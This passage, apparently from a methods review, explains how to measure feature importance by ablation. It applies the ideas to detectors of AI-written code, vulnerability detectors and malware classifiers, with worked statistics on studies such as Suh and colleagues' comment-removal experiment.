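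An exact calculation also takes a lot of computation because it needs a separately trained model for every subset of features. The 30 code measurements that Suh and colleagues started with have more than a billion subsets, so researchers have to use a sample of them.

One alternative is to report several numbers per feature. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) splits LOCO into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) defines such parts using the gain from adding a feature to each possible set of other features, including the empty set. The unique part is the smallest gain, the redundant part is the gain from the feature alone minus the smallest gain, and the synergistic part is the largest gain minus the gain from the feature alone. An identical cue has unique, redundant and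 synergistic parts of 0, 40 and 0 points of accuracy, while an exclusive-or cue has 0, 0 and 50. These numbers therefore separate two cases that Shapley values do not clearly distinguish.

Even a score for every subset of features doesn't always reveal how the features combine to predict the outcome. König and colleagues compare the outcome X₁ + X₂, where the features are independent, with the outcome X₁ + X₂ + √6·X₁X₂, where they have a correlation of 0.5. In both cases, each feature alone explains half of the variance and the two together explain all of it. In the second case the features both interact and overlap, and the two effects cancel exactly.

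### Why related features must go together

Leave-one-out scores do not add up to the value of a set of features. Their sum is 0 for the identical cues, which together add 40 points, and 100 for the exclusive-or cues, which together add 50. To learn what a set of related features contributes, a researcher has to remove the whole set, retrain once and compare the result with the full model's performance. Williamson and colleagues define importance for groups in the same way as for single features.

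In the feature table described earlier, for example, a classifier can compute the comment count by multiplying the lines of code by the comment ratio, so the count's ideal importance is zero whenever those two columns are present. In practice, removing the count might still lower the score a little if the classifier cannot easily multiply two columns, but that fall would measure a limit of the classifier. Removing the count and the ratio together measures what comments contribute beyond what the other columns reveal about them.

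Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest a way to find groups when it isn't obvious which features belong together. They compute the importance of the feature of interest, add the remaining feature most correlated with it, compute the importance of the pair, and continue until the group contains every feature. Under their definition, importance can only stay the same or rise as the group grows. A sharp rise suggests that the newly added feature had been standing in for the others, though an interaction or a strong new feature can also cause one.

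A group's importance does not determine how to divide the credit among its features. Researchers also cannot test every group, since ten features form 1,023 of them. They have to choose groups using knowledge of the data, for example that comments, docstrings and descriptive names may all explain what a function does.

### Why a rewrite cannot add information

Deleting a column or stripping comments turns each input x into a new input z by a fixed rule. By the data-processing inequality from information theory, z cannot carry more information about the label y than x does. That is, I(z; y) ≤ I(x; y), where the mutual information I(x; y) measures how much knowing x or y reduces uncertainty about the other.

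Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for accuracy, that the lowest error rate achievable on rewritten inputs is never below the lowest achievable on the originals. Anyone with a detector for rewritten inputs can use it on the originals by running the rewrite first, so the best detector for the originals must be at least as good. *Steps Towards a Theory of Visual Information* (2011) states the same bound for risk, the average loss from a classifier's errors.

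The rule for rewriting the data must not depend on the label. Variables can be renamed at random if the new names are unrelated to authorship. But regenerating only the AI-written files marks them with the tool's style, so the rewritten data can carry more information about the label than the original data.

If the rule treats both classes alike and the score still rises after an ablation, the rise has another source, such as the finite amount of training data. Turgeman and Tirer studied two overlapping clouds of points, one per class, and a classifier that assigns each point to the nearer class average, estimated from training data. They proved that when both classes have equally many training examples, some simplification of the data lowers the error, to a close approximation, for any finite number of examples.

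Suppose there are 2,000 input dimensions, 1,000 training examples per class, and classes that overlap so much that even the best possible classifier would be wrong 6.7% of the time. Their formula then gives an expected error of about 10.6% on the raw data, and about 8.8% after a step that halves the number of dimensions but keeps the direction in which the classes differ. The step adds no information, but it removes noise that the classifier would otherwise have needed more data to ignore. They saw the same pattern with neural networks trained on noisy photographs, where removing the noise first reduced the error, though by less when the training set was very small or very large.

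Stripping comments could help a detector in the same way, because it would not have to learn which words in comments are irrelevant. If losing the information in comments lowers performance by six points and easier learning raises it by two, the measured fall is four points. A feature's measured importance can therefore be too low even when it is positive.

The learner's design is another possible source. Some detectors read only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of a file. Removing comments lets more code fit within that limit, so the detector can use information that was in the original file but past the cutoff. The inequality applies to the whole file, not to the part the detector reads.

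The rise can also come from a difference between the training and test data. The inequality compares the best detectors for one population, but researchers often train on one source and test on another. Suppose that comments point to the right author 90% of the time in the training data and variable names do so 80% of the time, independently given the label. The most accurate rule for that data always follows the comments, because they are the stronger cue. If comments are right only 40% of the time in new data and names are still right 80% of the time, this detector's accuracy falls to 40%. A detector retrained without comments scores 80% on both datasets. Removing comments therefore lowers accuracy by 10 points on the original data and raises it by 40 points on the new data, although it adds no information.

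### Importance in the data and reliance of one detector

Leave-one-out importance in its ideal form describes the data. It measures how much worse the best possible detector would be without the feature, which can differ completely from how much one particular trained detector relies on that feature. In the example with identical cues, one training run might produce a detector that looks only at the first cue, and another run a detector that looks only at the second. Both are 90% accurate. Scrambling the first cue in the test data reduces the first detector to guessing and does not affect the second, while retraining without the first cue does not lower accuracy in either case.

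*All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) measures this kind of reliance by dividing the model's error when the feature is scrambled by its normal error. A detector that uses only the first cue has an error of 10% normally and 50% when that cue is scrambled, so its reliance on the cue is 5. A detector that uses only the second cue has a reliance of 1 on the first, because scrambling the first cue doesn't change its error. The existence of equally good models that use different information is called the Rashomon effect. The paper proposes reporting the range of reliance among models that predict about equally well, which here is 1 to 5.

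A model can even rely on a feature that has nothing to do with the outcome. Ewald and colleagues trained a linear model on simulated data in which two features were nearly identical and both were independent of the outcome. The fitted model contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂, which is almost zero on the original data. When they scrambled x₁, the two parts no longer cancelled and the error rose. Part of the problem is that scrambling creates unfamiliar inputs, in this case pairs of values that never occur in the data.

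The opposite mistake is crediting a model with using a feature it never received. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. A type of Shapley value that takes correlations into account gave credit to body mass index, which was not an input. This makes sense as a description of what the data can predict, because body mass index is related to the inputs, but it is false as a description of the model. Chen and colleagues ask researchers to decide first whether an explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data". A customer who wants to know why a bank's model refused them a loan needs an explanation that is true to the model.

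Retraining without a feature tests what the remaining data can support, because the new detector can make the best use of whatever is left, including any substitute for the missing feature. A fixed detector cannot switch to a substitute. ROAR uses the same reasoning to test attribution methods, removing the parts of the input a method ranks highest and then retraining the model.

de Marchi, Kosorok and de Marchi (2024), in *Shapley Marginal Surplus for Strong Models*, go further and argue that only full retraining is guaranteed to identify the features that belong to the process behind the data. Replacing a feature's values in a fixed model, they say, always raises the error if the model uses the feature, even if the feature is unnecessary.

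Their argument is too strong. Conditional feature importance replaces each value of the feature with another that is plausible given the rest of the input. If the feature carries no information about the label beyond what the other features provide, the altered data has the same distribution as the original, so the expected error doesn't change. Ewald and colleagues accordingly state that a nonzero result from this method shows that the feature carries extra information about the label. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) defines the method alongside LOCO as a way to reuse one model instead of training two. However, generating plausible replacements is much harder for comments in a program than for a column in a table. For raw code or images, retraining is often more practical.

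Most retraining ablations estimate a feature's importance to a learning method, averaged over the models it produces from different training samples. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, a software package for measuring importance, place this target between the feature's importance to a single model and its importance in the data. The estimate is still limited by what the learner can use. A detector that reads only syntax trees, for example, will always show zero importance for blank lines. To get closer to the importance in the data, Burk and colleagues recommend a strong learner, found for example by comparing several types of model and their settings. If several very different detectors lose about the same number of points without a feature, the loss is more likely to come from the data than from a quirk of one detector.

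### Why "drives" needs more than a score difference

Papers often describe a fall in score by saying that a feature "drives" performance. That is a causal claim, but Burk and colleagues warn that feature importance does not imply a causal effect of the feature on the outcome. Verdinelli and Wasserman also treat causal importance as a separate concept, which concerns what would have happened if the feature had been different.

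An ablation is an experiment, so it can show that rewriting the files caused the score to fall, provided the researcher changed nothing but the files and repeated the training often enough to rule out chance. To attribute the fall to the comments, the researcher must also show that the rewrite changed nothing else that matters, such as the length of the file. If the score doesn't fall, the original detector may still have relied entirely on comments, because the retrained detector could have used a substitute.

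A score difference also cannot show why a feature predicts the label. Ideal leave-one-out importance depends only on how features and labels occur together in the population. For example, two datasets might each have comments in 90% of AI-written files and 10% of human-written files. In the first, language models comment more than people do when given the same task. In the second, they comment equally often when given the same task, but the researchers asked the models for explained solutions and took the human files from a programming contest, where people rarely explain their code. If the datasets are otherwise alike, comments have the same importance in both. A detector that relies on comments might work on new files in the first case but would fail in the second once people and models received the same instructions.

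To tell these cases apart, researchers have to change how the data is produced, for example by giving people and models the same instructions about comments and then retraining the detector. Without such an experiment, a claim about a feature's importance should stay close to what the researcher did. Suh and colleagues can say that their detector's F1 fell when they removed comments from the programs in their datasets, but that fall alone does not show that language models have a distinctive habit of commenting.

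## Experiments that retrain the detector on each variant

When researchers retrain a detector without a feature, the drop in score only estimates what the feature added to the rest of the file. Many published ablations of detectors are small, so their estimates are rough.

### Comments and names in AI-written code

Suh and colleagues ran an ablation of this kind in 2024. They took human-written code from three collections. MBPP contains 974 short Python problems with solutions by crowd workers. HumanEval-X contains programming tasks with solutions in several languages, of which they used Python, Java and C++. CodeSearchNet contains functions from public GitHub repositories, from which they sampled Python and Java. Four language models (ChatGPT, GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Starcoder2-Instruct) wrote code for the same specifications. Pairing each model with each of the six combinations of collection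 and language gave 24 datasets, and Suh and colleagues trained a separate detector on each.

Suh and colleagues' best detector parses a file into a syntax tree, then walks the tree from the root and records each node's name, marking where the node opens and closes. CodeT5+, a language model pre-trained on code, turns this sequence into an embedding, and a small classifier learns to separate embeddings of human code from those of AI code. For the ablation, they made the three variants described earlier (no comments, uniform variable names, uniform method names), computed new embeddings and trained new classifiers.

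Only the classifier was retrained, and CodeT5+ was left unchanged. If a variant looks unlike the code CodeT5+ was trained on, its embedding may be worse, and retraining the classifier cannot fully correct for that. This could account for part of any drop in score.

The table gives the average F1 for each generating model.

| Version of the code | ChatGPT | Gemini Pro | GPT-4 | Starcoder2 | All four |
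|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.80 | 72.97 | 82.10 | 85.33 | 82.55 |
| No comments | 83.43 | 72.68 | 77.37 | 81.45 | 78.73 |
| Uniform variable names | 85.40 | 74.56 | 83.39 | 85.34 | 82.17 |
| Uniform method names | 88.33 | 74.97 | 80.83 | 87.20 | 82.83 |

Removing comments lowered F1 by 6.37 points for ChatGPT's code, 4.73 for GPT-4's, 3.88 for Starcoder2's and only 0.29 for Gemini Pro's. The detectors of Gemini Pro's code also performed worst before comments were removed. Suh and colleagues compared the embeddings of human and AI solutions to the same tasks and found that Gemini Pro's were closest to the human ones. Its comments may also have been more like human comments, in which case removing them would take away little that helps a detector, but the experiment does not test this.

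Without comments, the share of AI files that the detectors labelled as human rose from 20.4% to 24.9%, and the share of human files that they labelled as AI rose from 13.4% to 16.5%.

The two renaming variants had larger effects on some models' code than their averages show. Uniform variable names lowered the score by 4.40 points on ChatGPT's code but raised it by 1.59 on Gemini Pro's and 1.29 on GPT-4's. Uniform method names raised it by 2.00 points on Gemini Pro's code. Renaming cannot add information about who wrote a file, so these gains must come from easier learning or from chance. A change of one or two points in this table is therefore weak evidence of how much a feature matters.

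When Suh and colleagues select their best detector, they say it uses logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. When they describe the ablation, they say the same detector uses gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The baseline scores are the same in both places. The discrepancy does not matter if one of the names is a slip. But if the baseline came from logistic regression and the variants from gradient boosting, some of the differences in the table come from the change of classifier.

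Suh and colleagues also ran the ablation only on test files from the same collection as the training files. On other collections, where F1 is only about 43, the detectors labelled about 70% of human files as AI-written. Comments could add 3.8 points within a collection but add nothing, or even lower the score, outside it. Their classifier trained on eight code measurements was worse within collections (74.98) but better across them (51.03), so the ranking of detectors can reverse between the two settings, and the ranking of features might too.

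These results describe language models from 2023 and 2024, and models have changed a lot since then. When Suh and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge authorship without any training examples, it labelled nearly every file as human. In *Agent or Human?* (October 2026), a study of detecting code changes made by AI agents, the language model gpt-6-sol did about as well without fine-tuning as a classifier trained for the task. The two tasks differ, but the contrast is a reason not to assume that current models comment their code as ChatGPT did in 2024.

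### What a p-value of 0.45 means here

Suh and colleagues compared the F1 scores with and without comments using Welch's t-test, a test of whether the averages of two groups differ by more than expected from their spread. The p-value was 0.4543. They also calculated Cohen's d, an effect size equal to the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread (standard deviation) of the scores, and it was 0.2178. The researchers concluded that comments affect the detector but that the impact is "statistically insignificant with a small effect size".

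The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if removing comments had no effect, not the probability that comments don't matter. To interpret a high p-value, we need to know how large an effect the test could have detected. The calculations below are not in the paper, but they use only its published difference, p-value and effect size.

The 24 detectors differ a great deal in F1. If 3.82 points is 0.2178 standard deviations, one standard deviation is 3.82/0.2178, or about 17.5 points.

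We can infer how many scores went into the test from its published p-value. With n scores in each group, the test statistic is t = d × √(n/2). If n = 24, then t = 0.2178 × √12 = 0.75, which gives a p-value of about 0.454, matching the published one. So the test almost certainly compared two groups of 24 scores, with one score per dataset in each group.

The standard error, which measures how far the observed difference is likely to be from the true one, is 17.5 × √(2/24), or about 5.1 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the observed difference, from a fall of 14.0 points to a gain of 6.4. The data are therefore compatible with comments helping the detector a great deal, making no difference, or hurting it somewhat.

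Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers often aim for 80%, which requires a true difference of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the usual 5% threshold plus 0.84 for the 80%). Here that is 14 points, so removing comments would have had to lower the detector's score from 82.6 to about 68 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If the true effect is the observed 3.8 points, the chance was about 11%. Detecting an effect of that size with 80% power would take 2 × (2.8/0.2178)², or about 330 scores per group instead of 24, where 0.2178 is the effect in standard deviations.

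A non-significant result from such a test gives little information about a feature's importance. The same applies to the renaming variants, which Suh and colleagues describe as having a negligible effect. If the spread of scores is similar for those variants, the confidence interval for variable names runs from a fall of about 10 points to a gain of about 10. To support a claim that a feature is negligible, researchers would first decide what counts as negligible, such as a change of up to two points in either direction, and then show that the whole confidence interval lies within that range.

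Whether the 3.8-point difference is small also depends on what it is compared with. Most of the 17.5-point spread probably comes from some datasets being harder than others, which has nothing to do with comments. Compared with other differences in the same paper, 3.8 points is sizeable. Suh and colleagues' syntax-tree detector beat their next-best approach by only 1.7 points, and with a score of 78.73 it would have come fourth.

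### Pairing, repeated training and multiple tests

A paired test would have been the simplest improvement. Every dataset has scores with and without comments, so researchers can subtract one from the other within each dataset. The dataset's difficulty affects both scores, so it mostly cancels.

Suppose a detector scores 95, 80 and 60 on three datasets, and 91, 77 and 55 after an ablation. The scores drop by 4, 3 and 5 points, an average of 4. An unpaired test compares this average with the spread of scores across datasets, about 18 points, and gives a p-value of 0.80. A paired test compares it with the spread of the drops, 1 point, and gives 0.02.

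Suh and colleagues publish the ablation scores only as averages per generating model, so outsiders cannot redo the test on all 24 pairs. A paired t-test on the four averages gives a p-value of 0.06. This is suggestive, but four averages are very few, and they are not independent because the four sets of detectors share human-written files. A paired test on all 24 pairs would give a p-value below 0.05 if the correlation between scores with and without comments were above about 0.87. That is plausible but not certain, since many of the test sets are tiny.

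Twenty of the 24 test sets contain between 31 and 40 files, so one file changes accuracy by 2.5 to 3.2 points. The observed fall is about one extra mistake per test set. A detector that is right 82% of the time in the long run will often score between 69% and 95% on 33 files. Rotating the test set so that every file is tested would give about ten times as many test files without collecting more code.

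Training is another source of chance variation. Most training methods make random choices, such as the starting weights of a neural network or the sample of files used to build each decision tree. A number called the random seed fixes these choices. If a researcher trains each variant with only one seed, a difference caused by the seeds looks just like an effect of the feature. Averaging over, say, ten seeds per variant removes most of this noise. It doesn't make the test set larger, so an experiment with 33 test files and 100 seeds still provides little evidence about how the detectors perform on new files.

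The recent study *Agent or Human?* compares a detector that uses the text of the code with one that uses only the commit message, the list of changed files and summary measurements of the change. (A commit is a saved set of changes to a project.) Both detectors score the same commits, and the researchers measure the uncertainty with a bootstrap over repositories. They draw repositories at random, allowing repeats, compute the difference in performance between the two detectors on that draw, and repeat this many times. The middle 95% of the differences gives a confidence interval. They draw whole repositories because commits from one project resemble each other, and treating them as independent would make the interval too narrow.

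Each ablation in that study also repeats feature selection and the tuning of settings, using only training data. Otherwise, the ablated detector would use settings chosen for the full set of features, which would make the removed feature look more important than it is.

Testing several features also raises the chance of a false positive. With three independent tests at the 5% threshold, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. To limit this, Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/3, the next with 0.05/2 and the largest with 0.05, stopping at the first that fails. The table above has 12 differences between a variant and the original, one for each combination of variant and generating model. The largest is the 6.37-point fall for comments in ChatGPT's code, and the largest of many noisy estimates tends to be an overestimate. Correcting for multiple tests would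 make it harder for Suh and colleagues to detect an effect of comments, although pairing would make it easier.

### Detectors that improved without comments

Some researchers have found that detectors do better when comments are removed. Nguyen, Di Rocco and colleagues (2023), in *Is this Snippet Written by ChatGPT?*, introduced GPTSniffer, the detector that Suh and colleagues later found labels most files as AI-written. They built it by further training CodeBERT, a language model pre-trained on code, to tell ChatGPT's Java code from people's. Their "paired" data consists of 601 human and 609 ChatGPT solutions to the same exercises from a Java textbook. Their "mixed" data adds 137 popular human snippets from GitHub and 137 unrelated ChatGPT programs.

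The researchers removed features one after another and retrained the detector at each step. Each row of the table includes the removals from the rows above it, except that the row with descriptive class names replaces the row directly above it.

| Step | Accuracy, mixed data | Accuracy, paired data |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Remove package definitions | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Remove imports of the project's own packages | 0.95 | 1.00 |
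| Remove comments | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Give human classes ChatGPT's class names | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Give human classes descriptive names | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Remove all imports | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Remove tabs and line breaks | 0.90 | 0.99 |

From the left column, Nguyen and colleagues concluded that removing comments and package names improves the detector, and they recommended "aggressive preprocessing". The evidence for removing comments is a gain of one point of accuracy on 295 test files, or about three files, and they report only a single score for each step. Elsewhere, they compare GPTSniffer with two commercial tools using McNemar's test, a suitable paired test that uses only the files on which two detectors disagree and checks whether one is right more often than chance would explain. Applying it to the comment step could not have shown a significant difference. Even if the two detectors disagreed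 on only three files and the comment-free one was right on all three, the p-value would be 0.25.

In the paired data, removing comments lowered accuracy by a point. This dip is probably noise, because accuracy returned to 1.00 in the next three rows even though the comments were still missing.

When scores are this close to perfect, removing a feature may not show how informative it is. ChatGPT never wrote a package definition, so any file with one had a human author. Yet removing package definitions did not lower the score on the paired data and lowered it by one point on the mixed data. The human files had other distinguishing features, including numbered class names such as Exercise17_06 and, in the textbook's repository, an opening comment that states the exercise. When cues are redundant, the order of removal matters because a feature removed late has fewer substitutes left. That may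 be why the larger drops come near the end of the table, when imports and line breaks are removed.

Nguyen, Di Rocco and colleagues (2024), in *GPTSniffer*, kept these results and added a test in which they asked ChatGPT to disguise its code as a beginner's work. The detector labelled all 400 disguised files correctly. But these test sets contained no human code, and a detector trained on the same paired data had labelled 75% of unfamiliar human files as ChatGPT's. A detector that so often labels code as ChatGPT's will do well on a test that contains only ChatGPT's code.

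Dihan and Muhtasim (2026) achieved a larger improvement with *LLMSniffer*, which trains a related model, GraphCodeBERT, in two stages. The first stage pulls the embeddings of files with the same label together and pushes those with different labels apart, and the second trains a classifier on the embeddings. They tested on 273 files from a different source than the training files. Their first version, which kept comments and used a simple linear classifier, reached an accuracy of 0.70, the same as GPTSniffer. Their final version reached 0.78, classifying about 22 more files correctly.

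Between the two versions, Dihan and Muhtasim both removed the comments and replaced the linear classifier with a larger one made of several layers. They write that both changes are important, but their experiment cannot show that. Testing each change separately would take two more detectors, one with the linear classifier and no comments, and one with the larger classifier and comments. The four scores would also show whether either change helps only when combined with the other.

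Even a clean comparison would not show why removing comments helped. Dihan and Muhtasim suggest that it keeps the detector from learning superficial habits of style, which is reasonable when the test files come from a new source. But their model has a 512-token limit, so the gain could also come from the extra code that fits without comments. Cutting the files to equal amounts of code before removing the comments would separate these explanations.

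The three studies disagree on whether removing comments lowers or raises a detector's performance, even for code written by ChatGPT. On that code, Suh and colleagues measured a drop of 6.4 points, while Nguyen and colleagues measured a gain of one point. These two studies used different programming tasks, and one detector read syntax trees while the other read the program's text. None of the three studies used a test that could reliably detect a modest effect.

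The choice of metric can also make an effect look small. The detector in *From Tokens to Files* (October 2026) combines scores from one model adapted to AI-written code and another adapted to human code. Leaving out the comment tokens lowered its AUROC by 0.035, but its TPR at 1% FPR fell from 47.1% to 21.4%. Someone using this detector to accuse students of cheating would want very few false alarms, and at 1% FPR, comments account for more than half of the detections.

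Other features may also be more worth removing than comments and names. In *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026) trained a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, on simple measurements of 500,000 code samples. It reached an F1 of 0.971 on 100,000 others. They ranked the measurements by how much each one helped the trees separate the classes at their branching points. The average numbers of leading spaces and tabs per line ranked highest, followed by the share of blank lines and the estimated depth of the syntax tree. This ranking does not show how much performance a forest would lose if it were retrained without each feature, but it suggests that blank lines, which Suh and colleagues left out of their ablation, may matter more than the features they tested.

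### Training on one rewrite and testing on another

Retraining lets a detector adapt to a variant, but it may adapt to that variant alone. Niklas Risse and Marcel Böhme tested this in 2024 on detectors that look for security flaws in code, in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*. They chose six detectors built on language models, five of them from a public leaderboard, and edited C functions in 11 ways that leave any flaw in place. One edit deletes comments, and nine others rename things, reorder parameters, move code into a new function, or insert text such as comments, white space or code that never runs. The last applies a randomly chosen edit from the other ten to each function.

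For each edit, they measured the change in score in three situations:

- They applied the edit to the test files only and kept the original detector.
- They applied the same edit to the training and test files and retrained.
- They applied one edit to the training files and a different one to the test files, and retrained.

On the CodeXGLUE dataset, the original detectors averaged 65.7% accuracy. Accuracy fell by 2.5 points when only the test files changed, by 0.7 when the training files also changed in the same way, and by 3.2 when they changed in a different way. On the VulDeePecker dataset, F1 fell by 4.3, 0.8 and 5.9 points in the same three cases. Retraining on the same edit recovered about two thirds of the loss for the average detector, while retraining on a different edit made the loss somewhat larger.

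A detector retrained without comments may therefore have learned new superficial cues that happen to work on comment-free files. A small drop in performance after retraining shows that the detector can do nearly as well without the feature on that dataset, but not that it relies on more sensible cues than the old one. However, when Risse and Böhme applied a random mixture of edits to the training files, the detectors recovered part of the performance they had lost on an edit that was not in the mixture.

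Risse and Böhme measured test accuracy after each of ten rounds of training and, for their main comparison across detectors, kept the highest value, which inflates every score. Much of this bias should cancel in the differences between scores, but not necessarily all of it. They also checked 100 functions that CodeXGLUE labels as vulnerable and could confirm a flaw in only 68. Since 45.6% of the functions are labeled vulnerable, a detector that never raised an alarm would be right 54.4% of the time. The average detector was only about 11 points more accurate than that, so a loss of 2.5 points is substantial.

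They then tested whether the detectors respond to the flaws themselves. They built a dataset that pairs each flawed function with the version programmers repaired. The two versions share nearly all their names, comments and layout, so a detector can hardly use these cues to tell them apart. Detectors trained on the ordinary data were right 43.4% of the time on these pairs, worse than guessing, and 59.8% of the time after retraining on pairs. The detectors could learn something about the difference between a flaw and its repair, but much less than the usual benchmark scores suggest.

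The problem may lie partly in the task. Risse, Liu and Böhme note in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that nine out of ten recent papers in this field have a detector classify a single function on its own. A security researcher would often want to know first how the rest of the program calls that function. When the function alone does not show whether it is flawed, a detector can do better than guessing only by using cues that correlate with the label. An ablation can help find those cues, but they are still not evidence of a flaw.

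### Removing static or dynamic features from malware detectors

Malware researchers can remove a whole group of features by leaving its columns out of the data table. Static features, such as text strings, short byte sequences, and the system functions a program imports, come from reading the program file without running it. Dynamic features record what the program does while it runs in a sandbox, an isolated machine for watching suspicious software, and include the files it opens and the processes it starts.

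In the 2023 study *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, Dambra, Han and colleagues collected 67,000 malware samples, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 harmless programs. They extracted about 30,000 static and 90,000 dynamic features, then trained random forests on the static features, the dynamic features, and both together. They did this for two tasks, telling malware from harmless programs and naming the family of a malware sample.

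They did much more than the code studies to reduce the effect of chance on their scores. For the malware detection task, they drew five balanced datasets, split each into ten parts, and used each part once as the test set. Each score is therefore an average over 50 rounds of training and testing. The rounds are not independent because they share much of their data, but the averages are far steadier than the score from a single run.

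| Features | F1, malware or harmless | F1, which family |
|---|---|---|
| Static | 0.957 | 0.848 |
| Dynamic | 0.926 | 0.704 |
| Both | 0.948 | 0.865 |

Removing static features lowered the score for naming the family from 0.865 to 0.704, a leave-one-out importance of 0.161. Removing dynamic features lowered it to 0.848, an importance of 0.017. For detecting malware, the importance was 0.022 for static features and −0.009 for dynamic features, so the forest did better without the dynamic features.

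The negative value reflects a limit of the learning method, and Dambra and colleagues attribute it to noise from the extra features. Dynamic features are also often missing. In more than half of the families, an average of 77% of the samples lacked values in the four most useful dynamic groups, so the forest received placeholders instead. Malware may do nothing in a sandbox because it detects the sandbox or because its command server no longer exists.

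Adding the dynamic features also changed the type of mistake the forest made. With both groups, it caught 99.1% of malware, averaged over 13 kinds, compared with 96.7% with static features alone. Its F1 was still lower, so it must have raised more false alarms on harmless programs. The dynamic features therefore helped only for companies that care more about missed infections than false alarms.

An average over all families also hides which families each feature group is useful for. The dynamic forest perfectly separated 465 of the 670 families from harmless software, while the static forest did so for 242. The dynamic forest still had the lower average because it did very badly on some of the remaining families. A security team that wants a reliable signature for one family might therefore choose the features with the lower average.

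Dambra and colleagues also ranked the features by how much the forests used them, as Nirob and colleagues did for code. In the forest trained on both groups for malware detection, dynamic features received about 30% of the total importance. Changes to the Windows registry, a database of system settings, ranked second among all 15 feature types. Yet the forest trained without dynamic features had a higher F1. These results are compatible because a detector can rely heavily on features that lower its F1.

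As with the Android apps in Tegegn and Rubin's work, the study's two classes came from different sources. The malware came from VirusTotal, a service to which people submit suspicious files, and the harmless programs came from packages in Chocolatey, a software catalogue for Windows. Some static features may therefore separate the sources rather than the classes, and the large number of runs does not prevent this.

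## Experiments that change the input and keep the detector fixed

Dambra and colleagues trained new random forests for every group of features they removed. A fixed-detector test takes less computation because the researcher trains a detector once, edits the test files to remove a feature, and compares the detector's performance on the edited and original files. This test suits commercial detectors, which outsiders cannot retrain, and detectors that took a lot of computation to train. It also tests whether a particular detector uses the feature, which retraining cannot do. Its weakness is that the edited files may look unlike anything in the training data, so the detector may fail on them for reasons unrelated to the missing feature.

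### The same edit with and without retraining

The detector from the earlier example always classifies files by their comments, which indicate the correct label for 90% of files, and ignores variable names, which indicate it for 80%. Suppose AI-written files are more likely to have comments than human-written ones.

A researcher now strips the comments from every test file. The fixed detector finds no comments and labels every file as human, so its accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. A detector retrained on stripped files uses the variable names instead and reaches 80%. The 40-point drop shows that the original detector relied entirely on comments, while the 10-point drop shows how much comments add to what the names already reveal.

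Unfamiliarity does not affect the result in this example, because most human files in the training data also had no comments. Suppose instead that every file begins with the same licence notice. The notice carries no information about authorship, so a detector retrained without it performs just as well. But a neural network trained only on files with the notice may give erratic scores to files without it. A researcher who ran only the fixed-detector test might wrongly conclude that the detector had been using the notice to identify authors.

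A large drop in score in a fixed-detector test is therefore ambiguous. A small drop is easier to interpret, because losing a useful cue and being given unfamiliar files both tend to lower the score, and evidently neither did much harm. The feature may still be informative, though, since the detector may be unable to use it. For example, *Fool Me If You Can* (Uhm, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied models that judge whether two pieces of compiled code do the same thing. It found that reordering blocks of code misled a model that ignores the order of execution more than it misled two models that take it into account.

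Testing detectors on edited inputs with and without retraining gives a rough idea of how much of the performance drop remains after retraining. In the experiments by Risse and Böhme, retraining on the same edit recovered about two thirds of the loss. The recovered part includes any loss caused by the edited inputs being unfamiliar, but also anything the retrained detectors gained by switching to other cues.

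To make stripped files less unfamiliar, a researcher can train a new detector from scratch on a mixture of original and stripped files, with the same proportion of stripped files in each class. A drop in performance on stripped test files is then more likely to come from the missing information. However, the result describes the new detector, which may use different cues from the one the researcher wanted to explain.

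### Vulnerability detectors on rewritten code

In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested 18 language models on finding security flaws in C and C++ functions. They trained some of the models further on labelled functions and only prompted the others. They then changed the code in three ways: normalising it (tidying it according to fixed rules), abstracting it (replacing specific words with generic ones), and rewriting it without changing what it does.

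Most models did worse on rewritten functions that still contained the flaw, though by varying amounts. Li and colleagues conclude that the models cannot yet reliably recognise vulnerable code that someone has copied and altered. Most models handled abstraction fairly well, which suggests that they do not rely only on the words in the code. These results alone do not show what else they rely on.

The normalisation result comes closest to isolating the effect of unfamiliar input. Models did worse when the training and test functions had been cleaned up under different rules. Because clean-up should not affect whether code is vulnerable, the drop probably comes from the mismatch rather than from lost evidence of a flaw. Researchers can create the same mismatch by accident if they regenerate their test files from a syntax tree but leave the training files in their original layout.

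Edits that make a function longer could also push its flaw past the detector's input limit. The smaller models in the study read at most 512 tokens, and Li and colleagues found that cutting off longer functions causes a considerable number of labelling errors, since a function can keep the label "vulnerable" after its flaw has been cut. If inserted comments or unused code had the same effect, the detector would miss a flaw it never received, and the drop in its performance would not show whether unused code confuses it.

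The researchers tested their detectors on functions from the same collection as the training data, and also on functions from code changes that programmers made between October 2023 and October 2024. The table shows balanced accuracy for the five smaller models after training on equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of safe functions that the detector correctly labels safe.

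| Model | Same collection | New source | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 73.1 | 67.0 | 6.1 |
| UniXcoder | 74.6 | 68.6 | 6.0 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 73.5 | 67.6 | 5.9 |
| PDBERT | 78.3 | 71.3 | 7.1 |
| CodeT5 | 72.3 | 67.9 | 4.5 |

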